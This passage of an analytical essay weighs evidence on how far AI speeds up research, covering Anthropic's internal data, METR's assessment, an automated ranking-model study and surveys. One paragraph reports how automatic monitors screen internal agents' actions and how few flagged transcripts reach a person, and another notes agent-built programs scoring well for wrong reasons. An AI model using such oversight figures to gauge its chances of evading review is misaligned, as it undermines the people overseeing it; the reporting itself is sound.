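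Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, so about two-thirds of the work was still at AL3. Even AL4 requires a person to write the prompt and oversee the task, so people were still involved in the 26 per cent that Claude led.

Anthropic took its evidence from internal records, such as Slack messages, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model may mistake a confident progress report for a completed task, or miss a decision that two people made in conversation. Independent raters could check the ratings by grading a sample of the same records. The index measures who did the work, so it can rise even if the results get worse.

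Some supervision of AI agents is for safety rather than scientific quality. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automatic monitors screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These checks look for dangerous behaviour and would not normally catch a badly designed experiment.

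### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The main new evidence since October comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Researchers used AI mainly as an assistant and remained in control, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

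Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. On these estimates, AI added about 0.7 years of progress, measured at the old rate, to the past year (0.8 × 0.9). The scores come from easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

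Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, where users of the company's most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic survey.

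Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how individual and overall gains can differ. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

times as fast. Suppose the twelvefold estimate is accurate but applies to only half of the work. The whole would then go about 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast model could only double the speed. The slow half might include waiting for experiments to finish or reading the agents' code. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

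Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. According to his summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

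A separate Anthropic study, published in October, shows how much attention the agents need. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, reports the company's estimate that some teams would need more than half of their working week to read everything Claude produced in these sessions. Leaving agents waiting is inexpensive, but people cannot read that much and still do other work, so they have to decide what to leave unread. The study covers staff throughout the company, and the figures for researchers alone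 may differ.

### A human design and an AI extension

Wu and Hsieh (2026), in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, try to separate what people and AI contributed to one working product. They studied the search-ranking system that a large online travel platform uses to predict which accommodation a user is likely to click on or book. They measured its performance by averaging six AUC scores, each of which is the probability that the system ranks a random item the user chose above a random item the user did not choose.

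People first replaced part of the old system with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. This raised the average score by 0.118 percentage points, or about 12 more correctly ordered pairs in 10,000. The AI system then made a series of changes that added another 0.083 points. All the gains in the table are relative to the old system.

| Version | Main change | Gain in percentage points |
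|---|---|---|
| V2 (human design) | Added a transformer | 0.118 |
| V3.0 | Added information about position in the sequence and a new way of combining the results | 0.071 |
| V3.1 | Joined separate records of user behaviour into one long sequence | 0.068 |
| V3.2 | Lowered the learning rate | 0.159 |
| V3.3 | Marked the type of each record | 0.179 |
| V3.4 | Added information about time | 0.181 |
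| V3.5 | Changed the learning rate in four phases | 0.201 |

The human scientist set the goal, supplied the hypothesis that larger transformers would help, and gave the system the code for V2 as an example. The AI system proposed changes, wrote the code, ran the training jobs and analysed the results. Three language models voted on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change, and when they disagreed about the direction, the scientist decided. The scientist also sometimes redirected the work based on intuition and taste. Wu and Hsieh credit the whole 0.083-point gain to the AI system's loop, but some of it may depend on these corrections.

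The AI system's first two versions did worse than the human design. Because experiments took little time, it was practical to test whether the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, was the cause. Lowering it raised the gain from 0.068 to 0.159 points. Wu and Hsieh think a team that had to spend the full time on each experiment might have abandoned the new architecture. This is a plausible benefit of automation, but the published comparison doesn't include V2 with the lower learning rate, and the human design might have improved too.

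The human part took about a month and 150 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time, while the AI part took about a week and 1,650 GPU hours. During that month, the human team also built infrastructure that the AI system later used. Wu and Hsieh acknowledge that a person with the same computing power might have matched the gain. They consider this unlikely because the useful ideas came from language and image processing and had not occurred to the human team during the first stage. But that stage had a different task, and the team might well have tried such standard techniques next.

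Each result comes from a single run, so the tiny difference between V3.3 and V3.4 could easily be due to chance. The system also used the reported score to decide what changes to keep, which can inflate the final number. The platform later tested the new version online together with many other changes, so the study can't show how much the new version itself helped real users.

Wu and Hsieh found that the automatic score allowed the loop to run without approval at every step. However, programs could easily score well for the wrong reasons. Some faulty programs scored better because the agent had accidentally made the model larger, and finding such errors required someone who could read the code. The AI system kept written notes on each version to make this review easier.

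### Why Curie was of limited help

Curie is a system that runs computational experiments autonomously. In *Build AI Co-Scientists That Actually Help*, its developer, amberljc, concludes from user studies and personal experience that its usefulness is "very limited". The post attributes this to the way autonomous systems deliver a large finished result at the end. A small mistake in preparing the data can spread unnoticed through the whole analysis, and a slightly ambiguous instruction can send the run in the wrong direction. Checking thousands of lines of code may then take as long as doing the work by hand.

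The developer had a similar experience using somebody else's system. It was meant to shorten a tedious analysis, but its output didn't fit the research topic, and the developer had to do the analysis anyway. This resembles the co-pilot test of Agent Laboratory, where researchers had trouble getting the agents to carry out the project they had in mind.

The account is credible partly because it goes against the developer's interest in promoting Curie. But the post gives no data from the user studies, and it dates from around the release of Kosmos in 2025, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. The post argues instead for a system that works in small steps and shows its assumptions at each one. It cites an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which people analysing data felt more in control, and found the AI easier to check and correct, with such an interface than with an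 ordinary chatbot.

It also cites a larger comparison by Brodeur and colleagues, who had teams assess whether published research was reproducible. Teams that used AI as an assistant did about as well as teams without AI, and both did significantly better than teams that let AI lead with minimal human guidance. This is good evidence against leaving that task to the AI of the time, but not evidence that people do it better with AI than without.

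### What scientists hand over

Surveys give a wider view, though much of the available evidence again comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Eighty-one per cent had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code by themselves. Most therefore used AI for particular tasks and ran the analysis themselves. Laboratory scientists may divide work with AI differently.

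The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes a 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers. They used Claude most often for debugging and understanding code. They estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Such work can be valuable, but it complicates claims about time saved, because nobody would have spent time on it without AI.

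Records of actual sessions avoid some problems of self-reporting. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. This may be because experts give clearer instructions or because they feel safer delegating larger tasks, but the records alone can't show which. The sessions came from many occupations, so they are only indirect evidence about science.

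The disclosure forms from Agents4Science showed a similar division.

### More papers on fewer topics

Hao and colleagues examined the effects of AI on science as a whole in a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, which Bisht and colleagues cite. Requarth (2026) summarises the results in *AI won't fix a broken system*. Scientists who adopt AI tools publish about three times as many papers as others and receive nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrinks by nearly 5 per cent, and researchers engage 22 per cent less with one another's work.

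The study compares published research that used AI with research that did not, across the natural sciences. Nobody assigned the scientists to use AI, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. Suppose large, well-funded research groups publish 12 papers a year and small ones publish four. If only the large groups adopt AI, they will publish three times as much as the non-users even if the tools have no effect.

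The narrower range of topics is similarly hard to attribute to AI. Requarth points out that AI tools need large datasets, so they may draw scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. But scientists already working on those questions would also have had more reason to adopt AI. Following the same scientists before and after they adopt AI, alongside similar scientists who have not yet adopted it, would help separate the two explanations. Giving randomly chosen laboratories early access to a tool would be a stronger test.

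The study covers AI tools in general, including specialised data-analysis programs, and does not compare systems by their degree of autonomy. Its results therefore can't show whether an end-to-end system would narrow research further than a co-scientist system.

Requarth also describes a study in *Science* in which Kusumegi and colleagues examined more than two million preprints and found that researchers who used language models posted up to 60 per cent more manuscripts. Papers with more complex writing used to be more likely to be published, but among papers written with a language model, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Requarth suggests that some researchers are presenting weak work in polished prose. If so, part of the increase in output adds to reviewers' workload without adding much to knowledge.
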